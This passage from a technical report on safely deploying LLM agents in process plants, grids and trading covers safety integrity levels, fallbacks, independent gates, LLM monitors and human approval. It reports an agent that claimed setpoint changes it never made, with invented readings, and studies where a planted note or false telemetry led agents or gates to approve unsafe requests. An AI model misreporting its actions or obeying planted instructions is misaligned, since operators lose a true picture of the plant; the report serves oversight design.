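| Agent, with one more layer that stops nine excursions in ten | 1 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 usually requires more sensors and valves, more frequent tests and a stricter design process. These changes could easily cost more than the steam the agent saves.

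Under IEC 61511, an owner cannot claim a rate below about 0.09 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary control system, so a better test record would help only down to that limit. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls the clause that sets it probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. An owner who claims a lower rate is in effect treating the controller as a SIL 1 safety system and has to build it to SIL 1 requirements, which an LLM agent cannot realistically meet.

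The SIL measure changes from PFD to dangerous failures per hour once demands come more than about once a year, and the agent's credited rate is at that threshold. If the agent caused four excursions a year, multiplying that rate by the PFD would be misleading, because a trip that failed unnoticed would probably face a demand before the next routine test found the fault. Nearly every dangerous failure of the trip would then end in a release, so the trip could have at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures a year, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is again SIL 3.

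The additional layer in the bottom row of the table could be the program that cuts the steam at 2.2 bar. If engineers build it as ordinary control, the standard caps its credit at a factor of ten. Kenexis adds that one scenario can include at most two items of ordinary control, and the agent as cause and this program as a layer would be those two. The layer also has to be independent of the cause. Kenexis says a hot standby, a second controller ready to take over from the first, doesn't count as redundancy.

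An easier option for the owner is to use the worst-setpoint calculation that supported usage level D. If the trip passes, the analysis need not count the agent as a separate cause. Engineers may have to narrow the band for the trip to pass, which leaves the agent less room to save steam.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

A fallback is often a stop of some kind, but most guardrails for LLMs don't provide even that. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) observes that they typically detect a bad action without prescribing what to do next. A refusal usually does little harm in a chat window, but a plant, a grid or a market keeps changing after the agent has stopped.

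A fail-safe design goes to a state that needs no further control after a fault. The steam valve is fail-safe if a spring closes it when its air supply fails. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, often with reduced performance. It is harder to build and verify because the fallback has to control something for hours instead of closing one valve. The fallback also needs its own sensors and power. Aircraft need a fail-operational design, and Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing aircraft whose fallback is to circle in a safe place.

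The column can use both. If the agent fails, conventional control continues at a fixed setpoint, and only the trip shuts off the steam. A full shutdown and the restart after it both take the column through temperatures and pressures it seldom reaches, and during the restart operators are busy and some alarms may be off. Holding the last setpoint isn't always safe either, because a setpoint of 11 tonnes may be fine at noon but too high if the cooling fails an hour later. A paper in an IChemE symposium volume describes a dangerous combination of events that designers missed after adopting a general "freeze on fault" rule. Analysing the particular ways the control system could fail would probably have revealed it.

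On a power grid, the agent may be halfway through moving customers from one line to another. Stopping there could leave a hospital with a single supply, and reversing the steps in the wrong order could cut it off. The dispatcher therefore needs a plan before each step for either completing the transfer or reversing it. Cutting off some customers may still be right if it prevents a wider blackout.

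A trading agent might buy €50 million of shares and plan to sell index futures against them, so that if the market fell, gains on the futures would offset most of the loss on the shares. If a kill switch stops the agent between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the hedge, and a 2% fall costs it €1 million. A better fallback would block any trade that increases the firm's exposure but let a trader or a simple fixed program reduce it. The program needs its own limits, since selling €50 million of shares in a hurry can do as much damage as holding them.

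### How the surrounding layers can fail

LOPA multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the program at 2.2 bar fails in one demand in ten and the trip in one in 200, they should fail together in one demand in 2,000. But if one demand in 100 comes from a fault that also disables both layers, such as a blocked pipe to a shared pressure sensor, they fail together at least 20 times as often. Shared credentials also make layers dependent. If the agent's account can edit the gateway's limits, the agent and the gateway count as one layer.

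*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) placed a deterministic check between a source of commands and a simulated 14-bus grid. The check ran each command through a power-flow calculation before releasing it. In 500 simulated attack trials, 421 unsafe commands got through with no check, 210 with a filter for suspicious text, and none with the power-flow check. The same model was used to classify commands as unsafe, so the zero shows only that the program worked as written. When the real line ratings were 20% below those in the model, the check accepted 30% of unsafe commands. The commands came from a random generator, not an LLM, and each trial covered a single step.

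*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests approval gates when the evidence itself is false. The simulated network had 123 buses and 26 solar installations, and the gates judged 1,654 requests to let some of the installations export more power. Nearly all the requests were close to the voltage limit. Under coordinated false telemetry, a gate that used the same data as the agent approved 95% of unsafe requests, even with standard tests for bad data. Querying the compromised source again lowered this only to 94%. A gate that also read four independent customer meters and measured the response to a partial change approved 3.1%, but this rose to 20% when the attack was tailored to that gate. Without an attack, the same gate rejected 22% of safe requests.

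How the gate used the meters mattered nearly as much as having them. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, checking the voltage limit directly against the four readings let through 8% of unsafe requests. When Xia instead fed the readings into the general estimate of the network's state, 32% got through because the false data outweighed the readings. Honest mistakes were surprisingly hard to catch. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase, the independent gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meter records had the same labels.

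Xia also tested three Claude 5.5 models in 1,500 episodes. When the telemetry was false and there was no gate, none of 174 unsafe requests ended in a violation, because the agents usually chose to check the meters. A planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led the smallest model to approve two unsafe requests and the middle one to approve one. Putting the gate outside the agents removed seven violations and added none. In a follow-up test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool, and forcing them to use it made no significant difference. In almost all of the remaining violations, the gate had wrongly passed the request. A compulsory check therefore guards against an agent that skips it, but it can still pass unsafe requests when its evidence is wrong.

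Some hazards don't affect what a monitor measures. If the level controller sticks while the agent raises the steam, the liquid at the bottom of the column could run low, the product pump could run dry, and a damaged seal could leak flammable liquid. All of this could happen at a normal 2.0 bar, so the pressure monitor wouldn't act. Adding more layers against over-pressure wouldn't help either, so the team has to go back through the hazard analysis and name a layer for each hazard.

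Sequences of permitted actions can also cause harm. The agent could move the steam from 9.8 to 10.2 tonnes and back all day in permitted steps, wearing out the valve and never letting the column settle. Limits on cumulative change would catch that. A sequence is harder to catch when every step is safe but the last one leaves no safe options, such as a series of switching operations that uses up all the spare capacity. Most filters check only immediate safety, but *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses the equivalent problem for cars by checking whether a command leaves the rest of the journey possible.

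People may switch off or bypass a monitor that intervenes too often. One that checks the pressure once a minute and wrongly takes over in one check in 10,000 will interrupt the agent about once a week. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and they think this order was critical to its acceptance. Plant operators can't always switch a trip off, but they can ask for a higher limit or a bypass. Wider margins make unnecessary interventions more common. In Xia's simulation, a 1% voltage margin still let through 22% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected every safe request, because all the safe ones were within 1% of the limit.

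Evidence from physical equipment is much more limited. The experiments in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) used slow laboratory systems with a narrow operating range. The air-drying plant in *Narrow and Deep* is somewhat closer to industrial conditions, but it is only one test plant.

### Using an LLM as the monitor

An operator might want a second LLM to judge the agent's commands, because it can assess unusual situations that no fixed rule covers. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested this with 15 pairs of cases. Each pair used the same command in two machine states. For example, "set machine speed to 100 RPM" was safe when a protective light beam was clear and unsafe when something blocked it. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

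Without the machine state, the two prompts in each pair were identical, so no model could reliably tell the cases apart, even when given the safety rules. With the state included, the four models tested got 0, 4, 11 and 13 of the 15 pairs right. These were small open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, and stronger ones would very likely do better. A short program that applied the safety rules got all 15 right. This isn't independent evidence of safety, because the same rules had defined the right answers, but it does mean that using an LLM for these decisions added only a chance of error.

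Off-the-shelf guard models, which screen text for harmful content, are a worse fit. In the same study, Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

An LLM monitor also brings back the problem that the surrounding layers were meant to solve, because nobody can bound its error rate any better than the agent's. If it reads the same maintenance notes as the agent, the same hidden instruction could mislead both. It can still provide useful extra warnings, for example by flagging an odd pattern to an operator, but the owner should give it no credit in the LOPA and no power to overrule the gateway.

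## Placing human approval where it can work

Fixed limits can't cover everything, so an operator may also want a person to check the agent before, during or after it acts. With approval before action, usually called a human in the loop, the agent's proposal has no effect until someone accepts it. With supervision, the agent acts by itself while someone watches and can stop or correct it. With review afterwards, someone examines the record of finished actions, which is too late to prevent the first bad action but may help prevent later ones.

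*AllPath* (2026) describes an LLM trading agent that has run since August 2026 with simulated money and can revise its own trading rules. In one period a person had to approve each revision, and in another a revision took effect once it passed automatic checks. The person vetoed two revisions that had passed the automatic checks with no flaws found. Of the 19 rules the agent added on its own, the operator later removed 11. These removals suggest that the automatic checks had missed things a person cared about, and that review found them only after the rules had taken effect, though one operator's opinion doesn't prove that the 11 rules were bad.

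### Comparing time to harm with time to act

The team should choose between these forms by comparing the time until harm occurs with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act, plus the time the equipment needs to respond.

Suppose the program that cuts the column's steam at 2.2 bar has failed, and the operator has only the alarm at 2.5 bar. If the steam flow is one tonne an hour more than the condenser can handle, the pressure climbs from 2.5 bar to the trip at 3.0 bar in five minutes. On the previous section's figures, a cut in steam takes up to seven minutes to stop the rise, so even an operator who reacted instantly could not prevent the trip. With an excess of 0.2 tonnes an hour, the climb takes 25 minutes, which leaves the operator about 18 minutes to act. The alarm is therefore useful only against slow upsets. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, wants a wider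 margin. Under its *Early initiation of safety systems*, safety systems should not depend on operator action within about 30 minutes of the first indication that protection is needed.

The plant also keeps changing while a proposal waits for approval. The column's agent is not allowed to act on readings older than 60 seconds, but if an operator takes three minutes to decide, the approved proposal is based on readings at least three minutes old. The gateway has to check current readings again after the approval, and unanswered proposals should expire.

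| Action | Can it wait for a person? | Can a person prevent the harm once it starts? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column: change steam by 0.2 tonnes inside the band | Yes | Usually, if the drift is slow | Supervision, with review of a sample |
| Grid: open a line for planned maintenance | Yes | Perhaps not, if a crew is at work | Approval before action |
| Grid: isolate a short circuit | No | No | Automatic protection, with review afterwards |
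| Market: send a small order inside fixed limits | Often not | Partly, by cancelling whatever has not traded | Pre-trade controls, supervision of the total position |
| Market: sell €50 million of shares | Usually | Only for the part not yet sold | Approval before action |

### How much one person can check

The column's agent can make up to four changes an hour, so an operator in charge of ten such columns could receive 40 proposals an hour. If each takes three minutes to check properly, checking them all would take 120 minutes of work every hour, which would fully occupy two people. An operator working alone would either fall 20 proposals further behind each hour or spend only 90 seconds on each, with no time left for anything else. An operator who can spare 15 minutes an hour can properly check five proposals.

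Even a properly staffed review lets some errors through. One column's agent could make about 35,000 changes a year. If 1% of them are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 70 of the 350 wrong changes will get through. To meet the target of 0.1 dangerous excursions a year, at most one in 700 of these missed errors can lead to an excursion. The fixed limits have to ensure this, because the reviewers can't.

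The 80% catch rate is the assumption most likely to fail first. Engineers can count proposals, time the checks and roughly estimate the agent's error rate from testing, but the catch rate depends on the reviewers' state of mind. A reviewer who has approved 300 good proposals in a row may stop looking for a bad one, and one with only 90 seconds may skip the trend display. The errors that reach reviewers are also probably harder to spot than average, because the gateway has already removed the obvious ones.

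### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the system didn't flag.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM advice on 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the LLM's answer with its cited sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

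In 48 decisions, the physician's own answer was right and the LLM's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the LLM, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. If the column's reviewers likewise caught only about 35% of wrong proposals, they would approve six or seven of the ten in the earlier example.

These are small numbers, and the physicians decided which sources looked supportive, so a physician already persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more favorably. The test may also make ordinary approval screens look more effective than they are, because the physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the LLM's, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance.

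Other experiments had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. It is less clear whether hurrying makes people rely more on AI, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) suggests that this may depend on the task.

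Experienced control-room staff may well do better than these figures imply. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had paid online workers do tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work. Studies that did find bias in similar conditions found much less of it.

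### A trader who clicked through 711 warnings

The best evidence from trading comes from an incident that involved no AI. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell US$58 million of shares but typed the value into the quantity field, creating a US$444 billion basket. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, the order system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible unless the trader scrolled down. The trader overrode every warning that traders could override. Two hard blocks, which traders could not override, stopped US$248 billion. Another window then showed the remaining total of about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

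Supervision and review did not work much better. Because of staff leave, a different desk had taken over the monitoring eight minutes before the order, and it escalated none of the 284 information alerts that followed. Fourteen minutes after the order, the trader cancelled what remained of it, but US$1.4 billion of shares had already been sold. A separate monitoring team emailed the monitoring desk 20 minutes after the cancellation. The firm lost US$48 million.

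Automatic controls blocked or suspended about US$418 billion of the US$444 billion. According to the Bank of England, only 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, and traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease". The screen mixed warnings that needed a decision with ones that didn't, and an agent's approval screen could easily have the same problem.

### Alarms and the credit for an operator's response

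Process plants already have guidance on how many interruptions an operator can handle. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the targets from ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, and EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. In steady operation, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes. About two in ten minutes is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator takes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading turn around. More than ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood.

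Many plants have had alarm rates far above the target. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, eight in power and nine in petrochemicals. Operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. One incident there produced 8,500 alarms.

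Forty proposals an hour is nearly seven every ten minutes. The alarm statistics wouldn't include them, because the international standard, as quoted in ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition. A plant could therefore meet its alarm target while its operators had no time to think. Counting alarms and proposals together makes more sense.

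Protection analysis credits operators with only a modest reduction in risk. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, allows an alarm with an operator's response to count as a low-integrity function that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. If a larger reduction is claimed, the arrangement counts as a safety instrumented system and must meet the requirements for one. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors reduce them by a factor of five, so they would not qualify for the full factor of ten.

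The operator's response must also be independent of the other layers. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) says HSE would refuse credit if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, uses another layer's valve, or has other demands on their time. An operator who receives 40 proposals an hour has such demands. On the column, the agent and the program at 2.2 bar are already the two items of ordinary control that one scenario may include, so an alarm that runs through the same control system would earn no credit.

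### Designs that make approval worth more

An approval screen should let the operator check the proposal quickly. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A paragraph of fluent reasoning from the agent is probably the wrong thing to show. For the column, a better screen would show the present pressure and cooling-water flow, the proposed setpoint, and the highest pressure that a conventional simulator predicts over the next hour. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a grid design in which the dispatcher sees the predicted effect of each recommendation and the model's confidence in it, and can run a power-flow calculation to look for alternatives. The GridOptions tool in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical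 Infrastructures* (2025) offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line, so the operator has to compare them rather than simply say yes.

Some of the evidence on the screen should come from outside the agent's own inputs. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, or what they can see and hear. A field operator who reads a local pressure gauge can catch a faulty transmitter that has misled both the agent and the control room. Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than accepting it. If "approve" is one click and "reject" opens a form, tired reviewers will tend to approve.

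Two-person approval suits irreversible actions. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, together they miss 4%, or on average 0.4 of the ten wrong proposals instead of two. But two people looking at the same screen will often make the same mistake, and the second may trust the first, so each should decide without seeing the other's answer, preferably from different evidence. A second reviewer also doubles the work, to 240 operator-minutes an hour in the earlier example, so two-person approval is practical only for rare actions.

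Engineers can measure a plant's catch rate by mixing deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones, provided that the gateway discards the wrong ones even if someone approves them. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The test proposals also remind reviewers that errors occur, but the test is worthless if reviewers can easily tell which proposals are fake. During shadow running, engineers could borrow the design of *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Participants judged 20 slides alone and then with AI advice, which made it possible to count the correct judgements that became wrong after bad advice.

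The simplest way to protect the catch rate is to limit the number of proposals. The owner of the ten columns might allow five an hour in total and none during an alarm flood. The agent would have to drop its least valuable suggestions, so the owner would probably lose little. Cutting alarms helps too. ABB reports that alarms at a gas plant in Egypt fell from 400 to eight every ten minutes, while shutdowns fell from 25 to six a year. ABB led that project and sells such work, and other changes may have contributed.

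Operators also need practice without the agent. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails, but they give no figures, so owners will have to measure this themselves. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how a US national laboratory trained grid operators from four utilities on a simulator. A trainer stopped periodically to ask what had changed, what state the system was in and what would happen next, and scored the answers from one to five. A plant could run a similar exercise before it deploys the agent and repeat it every six months. Falling scores would be a reason to schedule more manual shifts.

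### Does every action need a person?

Official advice on human approval appears to conflict. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate tell owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology when no human is in the loop. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) says that having a person approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic" and that firms may need more sophisticated governance instead.

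Most of the gap comes from differences in the speed of the systems each covers. At three minutes per review, checking one column's four proposals an hour takes 12 minutes. A trading agent that sends one order a second produces 3,600 an hour, which would need 180 reviewers. By the time anyone approved an order, its price would probably be out of date.

Much of the remaining difference between the two statements comes from the consequences of a mistake. A wrong small order costs the firm some money, and a pre-trade control can limit the total, whereas a release of flammable vapour can kill people. The statements are also less absolute than they look. The security agencies say "limit" rather than "forbid", and Breeden rejects approval for *all* actions, not for large or unusual ones. A bank could follow both by requiring approval for a €50 million sale but not for small orders.

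The hard cases are actions that happen too fast for a person to approve and are too harmful to correct afterwards. Naming someone as the approver doesn't make such an action safer. The owner has to restrict it with automatic limits or prevent the agent from taking it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows for these differences. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 14 requires human approval before action only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A high-risk grid agent could therefore comply without a person approving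 each action, if its supervisor has enough time to intervene.

Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and telling reviewers about automation bias probably won't be enough to prevent it. Results from planted cases would be much better evidence that the oversight is effective. The article also requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. A button that only stops the software would not meet that requirement for an agent halfway through moving a hospital from one supply line to another.

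## Deploying in industrial process control

A process plant already has procedures for introducing new equipment, and an AI agent has to go through them too. The most relevant official advice is probably *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published in December 2025. It is written for owners of critical infrastructure and creates no legal duties.

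### What the agencies advise

The guidance has four principles. Owners should understand AI's risks and train their staff, decide whether the plant needs AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies advise checking whether an established tool would meet the need before considering a more complex AI system, so the column's owner should first compare the agent with a conventional optimiser.

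The agencies' Purdue-model table puts LLMs on the business network, where they may use data exported from the plant. Local controllers may run a small pre-trained model to detect anomalies. The agencies don't prohibit an LLM at about level 2, where the agent changes the column's setpoint, but an owner who puts one there can't cite the table in support.

Their statement that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions refers to functional safety, so it rules out an LLM that decides when to trip the column but not one that adjusts the steam to save energy. Their advice to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop still applies to the latter.

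CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate also prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI system has no standing access into it. This works well for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, since nothing has to come back, but the column's agent has to send a setpoint in. One way to stay close to the advice is for the agent to leave its proposed setpoint in a staging area outside the control network. The gateway then opens the connection itself, collects the setpoint and checks it. An intruder who took over the agent could leave a bad setpoint there, but would have no login to anything inside the network.

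Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for doing so. The agencies don't give thresholds, define how much testing is "sufficient" before live use, or specify what evidence an assessor should accept. Their worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. They set numerical targets for downtime (25% less), maintenance costs (15% less) and network load (at most 80% of bandwidth), but require only that false alarms be "rare".

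The guidance covers many industries, so it understandably leaves the column's owner to choose the numbers. The owner might return the column to conventional control, with steam at 10 tonnes an hour, after five minutes without valid readings, three rejected proposals in one shift, or an hour of product below 99% purity.

### Learned controllers on real equipment

Some plants gave learned controllers direct control years before LLM agents arrived. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. According to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first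 AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the system read thousands of sensors every five minutes, used neural networks to predict the energy use of possible combinations of settings, and chose the lowest-energy combination that met its safety constraints.

The system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action again. If the AI violated a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The engineers also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings.

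Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30%. Google and DeepMind measured this themselves against historical performance, a comparison that can't fully separate the controller's effect from changes in weather or equipment. It is unclear whether the system still runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control.

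*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with a better comparison, tested a similar controller on the chillers of a university campus and a mixed-use building. One method was to alternate daily between the learned controller and the existing one, so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the building controls, so this wasn't an independent test either.

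Their controller could guarantee that its own commands stayed within limits, but it could keep temperatures and other readings within limits only if its predictions were right. The building's management system therefore ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it on. The engineers also retrained the model every day. Daily retraining may be acceptable for cooling a shopping centre, but on the column, each retraining would restart the count of failure-free running time.

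The closest precedent for the column is a butadiene purification column in Yokkaichi, Japan, run by a company now called ENEOS Materials. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not achieved both. A reinforcement-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa controlled the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reports that basically no human intervention was needed and that the products met their standards.

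The preparation took much longer than the test. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then checked its choices against past records and live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Once the controller had direct control, fixed rules limited its outputs, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to conventional control.

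The plant formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. The baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the column uses. In 2026 an ENEOS manager said at Yokogawa's user conference that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems. Yokogawa sponsored the article that reported his remarks. All the results come from the two companies.

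Four years is a long record for a learned controller, but it supports only a modest claim about how rare failures are. Even if "no model-related problems" means no dangerous excursions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.75 dangerous excursions a year, above the example column's target of 0.1. This is consistent with the ENEOS manager's principle that the AI should never be the only safety barrier.

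These were all purpose-built controllers whose outputs engineers could bound. An owner who wants to use an LLM agent can copy their limits, fallbacks and gradual introduction, but can't use their record as evidence that the agent is reliable.

### What LLM agents do in plants

The least risky use is advice, though it can still mislead an operator. *Narrow and Deep* tested four open-weight models on nine tasks drawn from the records of an air-drying plant. Each task contained a plausible misreading. In one, two unscheduled stops of the drying unit looked like a fault, but the unit's automatic control had caused both. The models avoided the main misreading in about 60% of trials when given only the names and units of the measurements, and in about 80% when the prompt included a written description of the plant. With that description, the largest model avoided it in 98%. Error rates on routine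 questions would probably be lower, because these tasks target likely mistakes.

When the agents could search the plant's journal of past incidents, they did so in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. They scored better when the relevant lesson was already in the prompt. An owner should therefore describe known faults, such as an unreliable flow meter, in the prompt.

LLMs also write controller code, and Siemens and other automation vendors sell assistants for this. The output is a fixed program that engineers can read, simulate and test before it reaches the plant. This avoids much of the difficulty of assuring an agent, provided that engineers do review the code. They can similarly check process sequences written by an LLM. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), 88% of LLM-generated sequences ran successfully on a modular production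 system and achieved their objectives. That rate is useful for first drafts but far too low for running sequences unchecked.

Most experiments in which an LLM changes setpoints use simulated plants. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column with 20 combinations of faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling. To avoid a shutdown, an agent had to keep the plant running until the faults cleared. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. With three of the four small models tested, agents whose actions went through a validator reduced the number of shutdowns to between five and eight.

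The type of validator mattered most for the smallest model. Its agent had 13 shutdowns with no validator and seven when fixed rules checked the evidence, authority and procedure behind each action. It had 15 when a second call to the same LLM judged the actions, which is another reason not to use an LLM as the monitor. Some of the validators also predicted the result of each action with an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no exact model exists for a real plant. The experiment measured avoided shutdowns rather than avoided accidents, because the simulated protection system stayed active.

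Loss of cooling was the hardest fault. Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have saved the plant in any of the four scenarios that included it. With cooling loss alone, a low liquid level in the drum that collects condensed product stopped the plant after about 13 minutes. A team that watched only for high pressure would have missed the low level.

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), agents recovered from faults in 28 of 30 runs with one model and 23 of 30 with another. Most failures involved a cooling valve stuck nearly closed. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* explains that a temperature setpoint can be within its permitted range but unreachable if cooling is already at its maximum. The agent then has to cut production instead of requesting more cooling. Cooling loss is also the main hazard on the example column, so its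 owner shouldn't rely on the agent to recover from this fault.

Evidence from real equipment is scarcer. In 14 live runs on the Korean air-drying plant, agents had to bring humidity or temperature into a target band by changing one setpoint. They succeeded in 12 runs (95% confidence interval about 57% to 98%). The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of these were for a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change and one was too large a single change. The researchers had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so telling them would probably prevent many of these refusals.

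More worryingly, in at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it had never made. In one run it issued no command for over three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator supervising the agent through its messages would have had a false picture of the plant during that time. The column's screens should therefore take the current setpoint from the steam controller and the list of changes from the gateway's log.

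Vendors' claims go further than these experiments. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* advertises "agentic liquid cooling" for data centres, in partnership with CoreWeave and Applied Digital. Jim Gao, who co-wrote the 2018 account of Google's system, runs Phaidra. The advertisement is not evidence of how often the system fails, and "agentic" doesn't necessarily mean that an LLM sets the cooling.

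### Getting the agent through the plant's procedures

Installing the agent counts as a change to the plant, so the owner should put it through management of change, the procedure for reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. In the United States, OSHA's process safety rule requires this for covered processes unless the new part is a like-for-like replacement. The review records the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, its duration, who authorises it and any new operating procedures. The owner must also train the affected workers before start-up.

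The team should reopen the hazard analysis even though the agent moves the steam within the same range as operators already do, between 9 and 11 tonnes an hour. The existing analysis assumed a person who might hear a pump straining or remember that the condenser was due for cleaning. The team should add the agent, the gateway and their connections to the drawings, and check that the protection still meets its target under IEC 61511.

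The best time to get commitments from the vendor is during purchasing. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise owners to ask where the model runs, whether it can work without a constant internet connection and how to disable the AI features. The vendor should also agree to tell the owner if it discovers that the system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The vendor runs a factory acceptance test before delivering the equipment, usually with the owner watching. For the column, the vendor would connect the gateway to a simulated plant and try setpoints outside the band, stale readings and lost messages. A site acceptance test repeats the important checks after installation, with the real instruments. It might show that the gateway interprets values as kilograms when the controller sends tonnes, or that the setpoint doesn't return to 10 tonnes when a technician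 unplugs the network cable.

These tests suit the gateway better than the agent. A rule that rejects 11.1 tonnes will reject it every time, but 50 good answers from the agent in a day of testing still leave a 95% upper bound of about 6% on its error rate, so the owner needs the longer staged trial for the agent. With a hosted model, the factory test should also record the exact model version, prompt and settings, and the site test should confirm that the plant uses the same ones.

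After the site test, a pre-start-up safety review confirms that the installation matches the design, the procedures are ready and the operators have been trained. In the United States, OSHA requires this review when a change alters the plant's recorded safety information. Even when it isn't required, the review is sensible before the agent makes its first live change.

### Zones and conduits

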